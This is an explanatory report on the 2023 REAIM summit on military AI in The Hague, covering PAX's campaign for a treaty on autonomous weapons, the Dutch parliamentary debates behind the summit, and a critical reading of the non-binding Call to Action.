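# PAX and the 2023 REAIM summit on military AI in The Hague

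## How the summit came about and what part PAX had in it

REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of international summits on how armed forces develop and use artificial intelligence. The Dutch government hosted the first in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. It ended with a Call to Action, a non-binding text of 25 points. Further summits followed in Seoul (2024) and A Coruña (2026). PAX, a Dutch peace organisation based in Utrecht that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, was one of the organisations that ran part of the programme in The Hague.

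### PAX and autonomous weapons

PAX first wrote about autonomous weapons in 2011. In 2013 it co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that, according to PAX's *Killer Robots*, now has more than 200 members in over 60 countries. Since 2014 PAX has taken part in the UN talks on these weapons in Geneva. Its staff sometimes speak there for the coalition, as Roos Boer did at the session PAX described in *Machines mogen niet beslissen over leven en dood* ("Machines must not decide over life and death").

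PAX defines an autonomous weapon as one that detects a target and applies force to it in response to sensor data, without a direct human command. Once a person activates the weapon, it can attack for some time without anyone approving the particular strike, so the user does not know exactly where or when it will hit. PAX's examples are the Kargu, which a UN report described in use in Libya, and the loitering munitions used in the war in Ukraine, which circle over an area before striking. PAX's test for acceptable use is meaningful human control, which means that the user can foresee an attack's effects and judge whether they are lawful and ethical. States have not agreed on a definition of the phrase.

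Besides using AI in weapons, armed forces use it to analyse data, process surveillance and advise commanders, a use that specialists call decision support. Courthouse News described an app in Ukraine that combines satellite imagery with other information to help troops at the front fire at specific Russian targets. The app influences what the troops fire at, though they still do the firing themselves.

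States discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which bans or restricts particular kinds of arms. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* points out that the CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a formal decision. By 2019 the talks had produced eleven guiding principles, none of them legally binding. PAX blames a small minority of states for the lack of anything stronger.

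The difference between binding and non-binding texts matters throughout the dispute. A state that joins a treaty is bound by it and violates international law if it breaks it. A political declaration is a public promise, so a government that ignores one may lose some standing with its allies but breaks no law.

### From a motion on new weapons to a conference on AI

The summit goes back to a motion that eight members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, tabled on 24 April 2019. In *Motie van het lid Koopmans c.s*, Koopmans, Van Helvert and colleagues (2019) argued that new technology was producing weapons that were cheaper and easier to make and could kill on an unprecedented scale. These could therefore be considered weapons of mass destruction, they argued, yet existing non-proliferation treaties did not cover them. They called on the government to join with like-minded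 countries and be a "practical and realistic" driving force for a "treaty or other binding international regulation" to control the production, placement, spread and use of these weapons. They wanted it to be as far-reaching and widely supported as possible.

The motion did not mention AI or autonomous weapons. Koopmans, a member for the liberal party VVD, gave examples that August, when he asked the foreign minister, Stef Blok, what had become of his call for rules on weapons "such as drones and killer robots". In Koopmans and Blok's *Vragen van het lid Koopmans (VVD) aan de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2019), the minister was reluctant to class such systems as weapons of mass destruction, a label governments normally keep for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear arms. He also thought autonomy could reduce civilian casualties.

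Blok distinguished autonomous weapons from fully autonomous ones. Under the definition he took from two Dutch advisory councils, an autonomous weapon attacks targets that fit pre-programmed characteristics. People decide to deploy it, but they can't call off the attack once it has begun. A fully autonomous weapon would carry out the entire targeting process, starting with the choice of a military objective. Blok rejected fully autonomous weapons in advance as contrary to international law, and remarked that some people call them "killer robots". PAX uses that name for any weapon that selects and attacks targets without meaningful human control, so the minister and the campaigners could both oppose killer robots but mean different weapons.

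Blok's first full answer to the request for a treaty was close to a refusal. In a letter of 20 September 2019, which the Tweede Kamer published as *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2019), he wrote that existing international law sufficed for the time being. He did not favour new rules written only for possible future weapons, feared that such rules would hamper useful civilian work, and considered the technologies too varied for one general treaty. He offered agreements on separate areas instead. A year later, in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2020), he still considered existing law sufficient but announced a meeting of legal experts to look for gaps in it.

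The experts met in November 2020. According to *Antwoord van minister Blok* (Blok, 2021), dated 22 March 2021, their main conclusion was that the law applied in full and was adequate for now, though states might have to reinterpret it later. In the same answers, Blok nevertheless came closer to the motion than before. He planned a conference that year to launch an arms control initiative for one or a few technologies, "for example drone swarms and robotics", covering them from design and production to export and use. One possible result, he suggested, was a draft of international regulation for consultation.

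By the autumn both the subject and the aim had changed. Ben Knapen, by then foreign minister, told parliament on 11 October 2021 that the conference would take place in late 2022 and deal with the responsible military use of new technologies, "specifically" AI. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2021), he chose AI because it was among the most disruptive technologies, had many military applications and was central to the debate. He wanted a concrete step towards international agreements on norms for military AI, based on existing law. He also wanted to preserve the Dutch technological edge and a level playing field for Dutch companies, neither of which the motion had mentioned. He planned to involve companies, research institutes and civil society because civilian developers do most of the work on AI. He also wanted to involve countries beyond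 the like-minded ones, because he expected agreements to work better the more states supported them.

Seven months before the conference opened, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2022) described it as carrying out the motion. Members had that letter before them when they debated autonomous weapons in October 2022. Another letter, dated 26 January 2023, set out the plan for a final declaration (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie*, 2023). In it, the ministers called meaningful human control essential for weapons, but argued that AI would matter just as much for data analysis, decision support and reconnaissance.

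The parliamentary papers consistently date the summit's origins to April 2019, but some press reports give 2021. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) traced the summit to a 2021 motion for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and Courthouse News traced it to a 2021 letter from parliament. Knapen's announcement of October 2021 may be the source of the confusion.

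### The two days in The Hague

The Dutch ministries of foreign affairs and defence jointly organised the summit at the World Forum conference centre. The open programme consisted of panels, company demonstrations, an academic forum and a game for students. Government representatives held a closed meeting on the second day. The hosts did not invite Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine, but did invite China as a key player in the technology, according to AFP's *Killer AI?* (2023).

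Wopke Hoekstra, by then foreign minister, drew on the history of arms control in his speeches but argued that AI needed a different approach. At the opening, Hoekstra (2023), in *Speech Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the opening of the REAIM Summit*, recalled that the bans on expanding bullets and on chemical and biological weapons had come only after the harm, and saw a chance to act earlier this time. The next day, Hoekstra (2023), in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit Ministerial Round Table*, cited the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which states agreed before anyone had deployed the weapon. But he argued that a laser made to blind has one purpose, whereas AI is code that is neither good nor evil, so the effort had to be "very different from traditional arms control". In his closing speech he called AI much more a matter of risk management, though a motion had asked for a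 treaty.

The summit drew more people than the 1,000 to 1,500 the organisers had expected in their call for session proposals, the Government of the Netherlands' *CFP REAIM 2023* (2022). Hoekstra and the defence minister, Kajsa Ollongren, reported about 2,000 participants from more than 100 countries, 80 state delegations and more than 45 breakout sessions. These figures come from their letter of 23 June 2023, which has the same title as the January one, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2023). A post on the summit's Twitter account, reproduced in Gizmodo's *Over 2,500 people attended REAIM*, had put attendance at 2,500. The ministers also wrote that the conference had increased understanding between the groups present. Their only evidence was the turnout and the endorsements, which cannot show whether anyone changed their mind.

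The number of states that endorsed the Call to Action varies more awkwardly, because it fell:

| Source | When | Endorsing states |
|---|---|---|
| Hoekstra's closing speech | 16 February 2023 | more than 60 |
| Just Security | March 2023 | 57 |
| Ministers' letter to parliament | 23 June 2023 | more than 50 |

*Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event* (Hoekstra, 2023) gives the first figure, 60. Courthouse News also reported 60 that day, with twenty other states attending but not signing, which adds up to the 80 delegations. Just Security's figure of 57 is consistent with the June letter but not with the speech. The foreign ministry kept an official list of endorsing countries on the government's website, and the ministers linked to it in June as the "current" list, so the count depends on the date. Changes to the list would more easily explain a rise than a fall.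 Hoekstra may have included states that had signalled support but not yet confirmed it, though no official paper gives a reason for the difference. Without a dated copy of the list, 57 is the best figure for the first weeks. It includes the United States and China. India, Brazil and South Africa attended but did not sign.

### PAX's place on the programme

When registration opened on 1 December 2022, the Dutch government announced that companies, universities and civil society organisations would host segments of the summit. It named PAX and the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with risks from AI, alongside arms manufacturers such as BAE Systems and Thales. The announcement, *Registration now open for REAIM Summit 2023*, did not give a topic for PAX's segment.

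Hosting a segment meant running an event, and the organisers' call had offered outside groups the chance to hold workshops, panels, debates and demonstrations. It did not include a seat in the governments' closed meeting. The ministers told parliament that they had consulted a group of countries on the Call to Action for a year and a half, and that the text also reflected conversations with companies, academics and civil society. They did not name the organisations, so it is not possible to tell from their account whether PAX influenced the wording.

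No programme entry, recording or report of PAX's session has turned up, so what it covered and who spoke there are also unknown. Some other hosts' sessions are better documented. According to IRW, Utrecht University's research programme on remote warfare, a project at the university put its session on algorithmic warfare online and counted more than 300 people in the room. Woodcock's *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (2023) reports on a panel on decision support.

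The summit included sessions on autonomous weapons. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, published a photograph of a session on such weapons and humanitarian law, and AFP mentioned one titled "Regulating Slaughterbots". Neither connected PAX with those sessions. The closest documented appearance was eight months earlier, in June 2022, when Frank Slijper of PAX sat on a panel about regulating autonomous weapons at a symposium in Utrecht. According to a summary republished by HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, the panel considered a new multilateral treaty unlikely and saw more room for like-minded countries to set high standards and press others to follow. The summary does not attribute that view to Slijper.

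### The motion declared carried out

In June 2023 Hoekstra and Ollongren wrote to parliament that REAIM had given effect to the Koopmans motion. Their officials had been blunter in April, using the word *afronding* (completion) in the title of the internal memo in which they asked Hoekstra to approve the draft letter, the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Resultaten REAIM en afronding Motie Koopmans* (2023). The officials also noted that binding agreements on autonomous weapons and other military AI make sense only if enough countries support them.

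The summit delivered little of what the motion had asked for. The members had wanted binding rules, but in the Call to Action of REAIM (2023) the supporters only "invite", "encourage" and "welcome". The members had also wanted control over the production, placement, spread and use of a class of weapons, whereas the Call to Action covers the responsible use of AI throughout the military domain and sets no limits on any weapon. The ministers came closer to meeting the motion's request for the widest possible support, because they got both the United States and China to endorse the same text.

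In the Dutch sentence, "practical and realistic" describes how the government should push for a treaty or other binding regulation. The ministers could also cite those words in support of REAIM. The great powers were divided and the Geneva talks required consensus, so a government could reasonably call it realistic to begin with a broad conversation. REAIM can be seen as a first step toward binding rules, and the ministers called the Call to Action an important first step. But the final goal they named in June was agreement on norms for military AI on the basis of existing law, which need not involve a new treaty.

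The ministers added that REAIM was broader than the CCW talks and was not an alternative forum for formal negotiations or decisions on autonomous weapons. The treaty PAX wanted therefore remained a matter for the UN, where any one state could still block it in the CCW talks in Geneva.

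## The treaty PAX wanted and why the Dutch government chose another route

PAX had worked out what its treaty should contain well before the summit. Its fullest account in Dutch is *Waarom een verdrag voor autonome wapens noodzakelijk is* ("Why a treaty on autonomous weapons is necessary"), a policy brief with recommendations to the government. The file's web address includes the date June 2023, but the text refers to a CCW conference at the end of 2021 as still to come. The brief therefore sets out the demand PAX brought to The Hague, rather than a reaction to the Call to Action.

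### What PAX found missing in existing law

The Dutch government maintained that the existing law of war was enough. PAX accepted that this law applies to autonomous weapons, but argued that it has three gaps. It does not settle how much control a person must keep or what form that control must take, and states in Geneva interpret it differently. It leaves unclear who is legally responsible when an autonomous weapon violates the law. It also governs only the use of weapons in war, not their development, production and spread in peacetime.

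PAX thought a treaty could close these gaps, introduce export controls and set up a group of international experts to check compliance. Much of the technology also has civilian uses, and PAX's model for this was the Chemical Weapons Convention, which restricts military uses of chemicals without needlessly hampering civilian ones.

The evidence is strongest for the gap on human control, because the government conceded it. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer on 17 June 2022, Hoekstra and Ollongren wrote that states did not agree on whether to use the phrase "meaningful human control" or on what it meant. Some preferred "appropriate human control" or "human judgement".

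PAX's point about responsibility is weaker, because the same brief quotes a study by SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross that places the legal duties on the people who plan, decide on and carry out an attack. It may still be hard to hold a commander to account for a strike he could not have foreseen, but PAX does not work through such a case.

Some law does apply in peacetime, but it depends on states inspecting their own weapons. Under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, states must check whether they could use a new weapon lawfully. The Netherlands has a committee for this, and EU export rules cover weapons with autonomous features. PAX had for years criticised the government's trust in Article 36 reviews. PAX (2015) objected that few states carried them out, with little openness, and that cluster munitions had passed them. In April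 2016 PAX added that the reviews ignore ethics.

Ethics mattered most to PAX. It wrote in 2016 that a machine should not make life-and-death decisions even if it could obey the law of war, because leaving this to an algorithm violates the dignity of the people under attack and of the soldiers on the other side. The later brief gives more space to Dutch security. PAX argues there that autonomous weapons make it easier to go to war, lead to an arms race and spread quickly, so any military advantage is temporary and others may turn the weapons on Dutch soldiers and civilians. In a radio discussion with Daan Kayser, who led PAX's work on the subject, Rob de Wijk of HCSS also expected an arms race. But according to HCSS (2021), De Wijk was certain that states would use these weapons, partly because they can spare a country's own people.

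### A ban on some weapons and duties for the rest

PAX's treaty would cover all autonomous weapons, as PAX defines them. It would ban those that nobody can use with meaningful human control, such as a system that uses machine learning to change critical parameters by itself during an operation. It would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. PAX considers it unethical to reduce a human being to "zeros and ones", and an affront to human dignity when no person takes an active part in the decision.

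States could keep all other autonomous weapons, but could use them only with meaningful human control. PAX proposed three types of duty to ensure this:

| Type of duty | Purpose | PAX's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | A person can judge whether the use of force is lawful and ethical | Understanding the surroundings and how the system works; enough time for a considered decision |
| Technological | The weapon's design supports human control | Predictability and reliability; useful information for the operator; possibly a way to intervene after activation |
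| Operational | Limits on when and where the weapon operates and what it attacks | Limits on the duration of use, the area and the types of target |

PAX did not think any one of these was enough. States would combine them to suit the situation, and the control they needed might differ between the open sea and a city.

This was a more permissive position than PAX had taken before. In 2016 it had insisted on human control at the moment when a weapon selects and attacks its target, and it criticised ministers for thinking that careful settings beforehand could be enough. PAX asked whether a weapon could search one street or a whole country, and for an hour or a month. It also pointed out that, after launch, a tank might drive into a populated area or enemy soldiers might surrender. In the later brief, PAX treated limits on area and duration as part of the solution and accepted that even design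 choices can contribute to control, as long as the user can foresee the effects of the attack. The ban on targeting people would remove much of the danger to soldiers who surrender, but it would not help a tank crew that surrenders after a weapon has been launched against their tank, unless the operator can still call off the attack.

### How far the cabinet moved

In December 2021 two advisory bodies, the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) and the Advisory Committee on Public International Law (CAVV), updated the advice they had given the government in 2015. In their report, published in English as *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022), they made ten recommendations, including that the government work actively for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and for international rules on partially autonomous ones, with meaningful human control as the basis. They also thought the Dutch armed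 forces needed partially autonomous weapons.

The cabinet replied in a letter from the ministers in June 2022. The ministers sorted states into four groups, ranging from those content with existing law to those that wanted to ban many autonomous weapons. They wrote that the Netherlands had long belonged to the second group, which wanted existing law clarified but would not commit to a ban. They now accepted in full the recommendation for a ban and promised to work for it internationally, for example through a protocol to the CCW. In outline, this was the two-part treaty PAX wanted, which would ban some weapons and regulate the others.

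PAX and the government were close on the rules. The ministers declined to define meaningful human control because the degree required depends on the situation. They compared an incoming missile at sea with a chaotic fight in a densely populated area, much as PAX had done. They also considered limits on the type of target, the duration and the area good starting points for regulation. PAX's operational duties consist of these same limits.

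The ministers feared that a ban would define autonomous weapons so broadly that it covered the Goalkeeper, an automatic gun that protects ships, or the Patriot air defence system. The treaty PAX proposed would probably allow both, because they fire at missiles and aircraft. Ollongren also told parliament that the Goalkeeper's operators decide where to aim it and can stop it. PAX worried that the definition would be too narrow. Earlier government policy had described a fully autonomous weapon as one that learns, makes its own rules of conduct and escapes human control. PAX replied that no army would want such a weapon, so banning it would leave many other undesirable weapons legal. The ministers partly met this objection in 2022, when they wrote that too narrow a definition would give the ban little effect.

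The Dutch government did not adopt PAX's proposed ban on weapons that target people. When a member of parliament raised the ban in October 2022, Hoekstra answered that the Netherlands should follow the law of war, which distinguishes combatants from non-combatants, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2022). In his view, a machine may attack soldiers if the attack is lawful. PAX opposes such attacks even when they are lawful, so clarifying existing law would not settle the disagreement.

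### The precedent of landmines and cluster munitions

PAX and the government also disagreed about where to negotiate. If the CCW could not produce a treaty, or only a very weak one, PAX wanted the Netherlands to start another process with like-minded countries. It cited as precedents the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions, both concluded outside the CCW. According to PAX, a group of countries with high standards took the lead in those cases and others often joined later. It argued that such a treaty also influences states that stay out, so a strong norm backed by most countries is better than none. PAX added that the Netherlands itself had hesitated over both treaties before supporting them wholeheartedly.

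PAX also used the precedents to answer the claim that existing law was enough. It argued that both weapons should already have been illegal because they do not distinguish civilians from fighters, yet armies used them on a massive scale for decades until treaties banned them by name.

The ministers had rejected this route in their June letter. They wrote that autonomous weapons were so strategically important that many CCW members, including the great military powers, had little interest in a separate process. They doubted that a treaty could be effective without those countries. They preferred the CCW because all the relevant states take part in it, and they pointed to its eleven guiding principles as proof of progress. Those principles are not binding, so they are weak evidence that the CCW could lead to a ban.

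The comparison with landmines has another weakness. A course text by the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium points out that many states thought they could do without landmines and cluster munitions, or at least partly replace them. But armed forces see autonomy as a change on the scale of the move from the horse to the combustion engine. PAX can reply that its treaty would not ask them to give up autonomy, and it argues that weapons under meaningful human control offer the same military advantages. This is not obviously true where the advantage is speed, because one of the duties PAX proposes is to allow time for a considered decision.

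Since then the landmine treaty has lost members. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving it because of the growing threat from Russia and Belarus (Liang, 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). All four left, and so did Finland. The Baltic states' withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025. MAG, a mine clearance organisation, gave the dates as 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February 2026 for Poland. According to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), no humanitarian disarmament treaty had ever lost so many members. Finland was one of the countries whose ministers PAX had cited as supporters of rules on autonomous weapons.

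Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) called the treaty effective and the withdrawals an unnecessary risk to civilians. PAX urged the five states to stay. Roos Boer, who leads its work on humanitarian disarmament, found the fear of Russia understandable but said that "these rules were not made for peacetime, they were made for times of war". She thought the supposed military use of the mines did not outweigh the harm to civilians.

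Boer's reply gives a reason why the five states should have stayed in the landmine treaty, but it does not show that states would be less likely to leave a treaty on autonomous weapons. The landmine treaty still binds its other members, and for more than 25 years it did much of what PAX credits it with. But Russia never joined, and the countries that felt most threatened by Russia concluded that they could no longer accept the treaty's limits. If the great powers stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, its members would face the same pressure to leave, over weapons that armies value more.

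Kayser also wrote that a treaty was politically feasible, in an article in *Ethics and Information Technology*, the journal that published a selection of papers from the summit's academic forum in March 2023. He cited a joint statement by seventy states at the UN General Assembly in 2022 as a sign of growing consensus. These states recognised the importance of internationally agreed rules and limits, but only "where appropriate and necessary". They included the United States, which PAX had accused of slowing or blocking progress in Geneva. The Netherlands had also signed, as ministers noted in written answers to the Tweede Kamer (2023). The Dutch signature did not mean support for a treaty outside the CCW, so the statement is weak evidence that seventy governments would negotiate one.

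### The debate of 5 October 2022

Four members of parliament attended the committee debate on autonomous weapons, one of them as chair. Jasper van Dijk of the Socialist Party (SP), who also spoke for Labour, began by reading from an opinion article by Kayser and Jip van Dort of PAX in that day's *Volkskrant*, a national newspaper. In the passage, they warned that armies were giving weapons more and more autonomy and that limits had to come quickly, while this was still possible. Van Dijk agreed with all of it. He called for a treaty that banned fully autonomous weapons and regulated the rest, and repeated the article's point that a country such as Russia could easily veto such a treaty in the CCW. Van Dort had previously worked for the SP as a policy adviser.

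Van Dijk asked whether the government could add autonomous weapons to the agenda of the February summit and start work on a treaty there. Salima Belhaj of D66, a liberal party in the governing coalition, made the same request. She wanted a parallel process with willing countries because the CCW had produced nothing in years.

The two other speakers, also from governing parties, were more cautious. Derk Boswijk of the Christian Democrats (CDA) did not rule out a treaty but wanted the Netherlands to sign one only together with its NATO allies. He feared that an opponent might suddenly abandon the treaty while the Netherlands still obeyed it. He mentioned the treaties on mines and cluster bombs, and the INF treaty on medium-range missiles, which had collapsed because one party broke it. The countries that later left the landmine treaty were NATO members rather than opponents, but his doubt that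 such treaties survive a serious threat proved reasonable.

Peter Valstar of the VVD objected to rules that allies did not support and that nobody could verify among potential opponents. He reminded the ministers of a motion adopted in December 2021, *Motie van het lid Van Wijngaarden c.s* (Van Wijngaarden, 2021), which stressed the importance of NATO's technological superiority. Valstar argued that it would be wrong to ban weapons out of supposed moral superiority and then expect the Americans to use them to protect the Netherlands.

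PAX's plan did not fully meet his demand for verification. PAX had suggested a group of experts but had not explained how they would establish whether an operator had enough time to decide or whether software could change its own targeting. This is harder than counting mines in a depot, because the same drone may be legal or illegal depending on its settings.

Hoekstra said the government greatly valued the contributions of PAX, the Red Cross and others and ultimately wanted to reach the same goal, but had deliberately chosen a different route, through the CCW and the UN. He thought a ban made sense only if nearly every country supported it and states could verify and enforce it. The landmine treaty would not have met that standard. Van Dijk had already asked whether the sceptics wanted to leave the existing treaties because others ignored them, and Boswijk said he did not.

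Belhaj objected that the CCW had already proved ineffective. Hoekstra replied that the danger was great enough to keep trying, and that the horrors of the war in Ukraine might encourage states to talk. Van Dijk then asked whether the minister would seek agreements inside or outside the CCW, and by when. Hoekstra called this a "life-threatening question" and gave no date. He also said the summit would not come even a tiny bit close to half solving the problem, though some members seemed to expect that it would.

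Members of parliament used PAX's argument to press the ministers, but the debate does not show that PAX changed policy. The cabinet had accepted a ban in principle four months before the article appeared, and it credited its two advisory bodies. Belhaj said that the cabinet had also adopted many points from her 2021 policy paper, *Initiatiefnota van het lid Belhaj over Autonome Wapensystemen*. PAX may have influenced the advisory bodies or Belhaj, but the public papers do not establish that it did.

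### What became of the agenda request

Hoekstra was sympathetic to putting autonomous weapons on the summit's agenda but promised only to consider how to do so and to inform parliament by 15 January. Van Dijk was not satisfied, and on 22 December 2022 he and Alexander Hammelburg of D66 tabled a motion for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons, "if necessary outside the CCW". According to the Tweede Kamer's *Autonome wapens*, Hoekstra advised against the motion because he considered a ban on all autonomous weapons unwise and, for the moment, not feasible. The motion, however, asked only for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which the cabinet had already promised to pursue. It would have added urgency and permission to pursue a treaty outside the CCW.

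The house rejected the motion the same day. D66 voted for it along with the left-wing opposition and several parties on the right, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Autonome wapens* (2022). The VVD and CDA voted against. A year earlier, Van Ginneken, Belhaj and colleagues (2021) had asked the government to argue for a protocol or a separate treaty at the CCW's review conference, but Van Ginneken postponed the vote on that motion.

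The promised letter reached the Tweede Kamer on 26 January 2023, less than three weeks before the summit. The ministers mainly referred members to their June position on autonomous weapons. They listed three main themes for the summit: the technical characteristics of AI, its responsible military use, and ways to govern it. The smaller topics included drone swarms, cyber defence, space and nuclear command, but not autonomous weapons as such. In an internal memo of 12 January, the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken (2023) had described the letter as an update on the summit's aims, not as an answer to the request, and had not mentioned autonomous weapons as a possible agenda item.

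The request was partly met, since some of the break-out sessions dealt with autonomous weapons. But the ministers told the Tweede Kamer in June 2023 that outside organisations ran most of those sessions, so the subject may have got onto the programme without parliament's help. Van Dijk and Belhaj had wanted the governments themselves to take steps towards a treaty in The Hague, but this did not happen.

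## What the Call to Action says and what its critics found missing

The REAIM Call to Action is four pages long. It has a short preamble, sixteen points in which the supporters set out their views on military AI, and nine more under the heading "Our call to action". Governments, companies, universities and international organisations can all support it.

### Who promises what

The verbs show how little the supporters undertake to do themselves:

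| What the supporters do | Their words | Points |
|---|---|---|
| State a fact or a need | "acknowledge", "recognise", "note", "realise", "see a need" | 1–8, 11, 13, 15, 16 |
| Back a principle or practice | "stress", "affirm", "reiterate", "promote" | 9, 10, 12, 14 |
| Ask or encourage others | "invite", "welcome", "support", "call on", "encourage" | 18–25 |
| Undertake something themselves | "will work to ensure", "strive", "are committed to" | parts of 6, 11 and 17 |

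In the nine points of the call itself, the supporters commit themselves only to continuing the global dialogue. They ask companies to share good practices and researchers to study the subject. In point 19, they invite states to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles, but don't list anything these must contain. A state could therefore satisfy that point with a framework that allows every use of AI that is already legal.

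The firmest language about people comes earlier, among the observations. In point 6, the supporters note that AI can shape decisions and write that they "will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable". This is a promise to try, and it covers responsibility, which is easier to preserve than control. An army can name a commander responsible even for a strike he could not foresee, although PAX's standard would rule out such a strike.

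In point 12, the supporters "reiterate the importance" of safeguards and human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". The last phrase could mean that a hurried operator is a poor safeguard, so designers must add others. It could also excuse weaker oversight when a fight moves too fast for people to follow. Courthouse News read it as a caveat and compared it with the remarks of Jörg Vollmer, a retired German general, who told the summit that the human always has to make the decision, but that there are exceptions.

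In point 8, the supporters recognise that a state that adopts AI too late may suffer a military disadvantage, while one that adopts it too early, without enough research and testing, may cause "inadvertent harm". They ask for more exchange of lessons on reducing risk, which addresses only the harm from adopting AI too early. But they do not rank the two dangers, so a defence ministry that wants to move quickly can cite point 8 as easily as one that wants more tests.

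The words "weapon", "autonomous" and "control" do not appear in the Call to Action. It prohibits nothing, creates no body to check what its supporters do, and sets no deadline, although Hoekstra told the closing session that there was "no time to lose". It mentions civilians once, in point 2, as people whom AI might protect. The preamble does stress that armed forces should use AI "in full accordance with international legal obligations". Those obligations already existed, but the wording means that no state can cite the Call to Action to excuse an unlawful attack.

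### One munition, two target profiles

A hypothetical case shows how the Call to Action differs from the treaty PAX wanted. An army launches a munition that searches 20 square kilometres for an hour and attacks whatever matches a human profile, without anyone approving the individual strike.

PAX's two-part treaty would ban this munition because its target profile is a human being. The ban would apply over an empty desert as well as over a city, however well the munition distinguished soldiers from civilians.

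If the army instead sets the same munition to match armoured vehicles, the ban on targeting people no longer applies, although the crews would probably die with their vehicles. PAX would still ban the munition if it could change its own target profile through machine learning during the flight. If the profile stays fixed, PAX would allow the munition as long as the army keeps meaningful human control over it. To maintain that control, PAX suggests limiting, among other things, the time between a person's legal assessment and the use of force.

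A square of 20 square kilometres is about 4.5 kilometres across. A vehicle at 30 kilometres an hour crosses it in nine minutes, and a person can walk across it within an hour. By the end of the search, little of what the operator saw at launch may still be in place. That might be acceptable on an empty plain, but near a town the operator would probably need a smaller area, a shorter search or a way to call the munition off. PAX gives no figures, so the states negotiating the treaty would have to agree on limits or leave them to commanders.

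The Call to Action treats the two versions alike. A person should remain responsible, and the army should assess the risks, test the system, train its operators and provide appropriate oversight. It may then launch either version if existing law permits. Existing law would often forbid the first, since a human profile alone does not distinguish a soldier from a farmer. Where only enemy soldiers were present, the attack might be lawful under existing law, but PAX's ban would forbid it.

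The Call to Action also does not define AI, so it is unclear whether the document covers a munition that recognises tanks by a simple radar signature. Such a munition is an autonomous weapon under PAX's definition, which depends on sensors and not on the type of software.

### When the machine only recommends

The treaty also has a gap. If software analyses drone footage and lists likely targets, and an officer approves each one before a gun crew fires, the software falls largely outside the treaty because a person decides on each attack. An officer who approves every suggestion within seconds might raise doubts about who is really deciding, but PAX's brief does not address this case.

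The Call to Action does cover this software. Point 6 is about AI that influences decisions. In point 13, the supporters recognise that military personnel should understand the limits of their systems, including possible bias in the data, and need training on how far to rely on them. The danger is real, because the officer may trust a list he cannot check. Opinio Juris' *'Responsible AI' in the Military Domain*, which grew out of a session at the summit, warned that military practice was already leaving operators less room for critical reflection. The ministers therefore had good reason to want a text that covered more than weapons, but this does not explain why it had to leave weapons out.

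### The reactions in 2023

Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, told Courthouse News that the pledge "lacks any kind of enforcement mechanisms" and adds language that "further obscures a way toward a legally binding instrument". *Nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, a Reuters story carried by iTnews Asia, also reported her view that it would let states develop military AI "in any way they see fit" as long as they could call it responsible. Dorsey co-leads Utrecht's *Realities of Algorithmic Warfare* project, whose page lists PAX and Amnesty International among its frequent collaborators. She was speaking for herself, and the text does lack enforcement mechanisms, as she said.

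Her claim that the Call to Action makes a treaty harder to reach is a prediction, but an Opinio Juris article gives a reason to take it seriously. If nobody defines "responsible", each state can choose its own definition and present a national code of conduct as sufficient. The article also accepts that political declarations could be good first steps towards a wider debate. It quotes Petter Bedoire, chief technology officer of the Swedish arms manufacturer Saab, who said at the summit that the law of war "is not precise enough" and wanted more guidance from governments. His comment challenges the Dutch position that existing law suffices, and it comes from a company that would have to follow any new rules.

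SafeGround, an Australian human rights organisation, said that the summit had "missed an opportunity" to discuss autonomous weapons adequately. It correctly noted in Gizmodo's *Australian rights group calls the summit a 'missed opportunity'* (2023) that the Call to Action mentions neither these weapons nor any prohibitions or obligations concerning them. Its complaint about the discussion is harder to judge, because some public sessions did deal with autonomous weapons.

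Other experts objected that the statement did not address the risk of AI escalating a conflict (Sterling, 2023, *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, Reuters). The preamble does list unintended escalation among the world's concerns, but the supporters propose nothing specific to prevent it.

Human Rights Watch compared the Call to Action with a communiqué that more than thirty Latin American and Caribbean states adopted in Costa Rica a week after the summit. Those states called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. In its *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons GGE Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), which Mary Wareham delivered in Geneva on 6 March, Human Rights Watch expressed disappointment that the Dutch and American texts both accepted the continued development of autonomous weapons within existing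 law. It feared that the texts could encourage even greater investment. Wareham and her colleague Bonnie Docherty quoted point 8 in Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*. That point does give states a reason to invest, but the article cites no government that has invested more because of it.

According to DutchNews.nl, Amnesty International campaigned at the summit, asking participants to sign a petition for a ban on killer robots. The petition was not an assessment of the Call to Action. A week later, Amnesty's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, responded to the Costa Rica communiqué by warning that killer robots risked turning killing into "a technical undertaking" (Amnesty International, *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots*, 2023).

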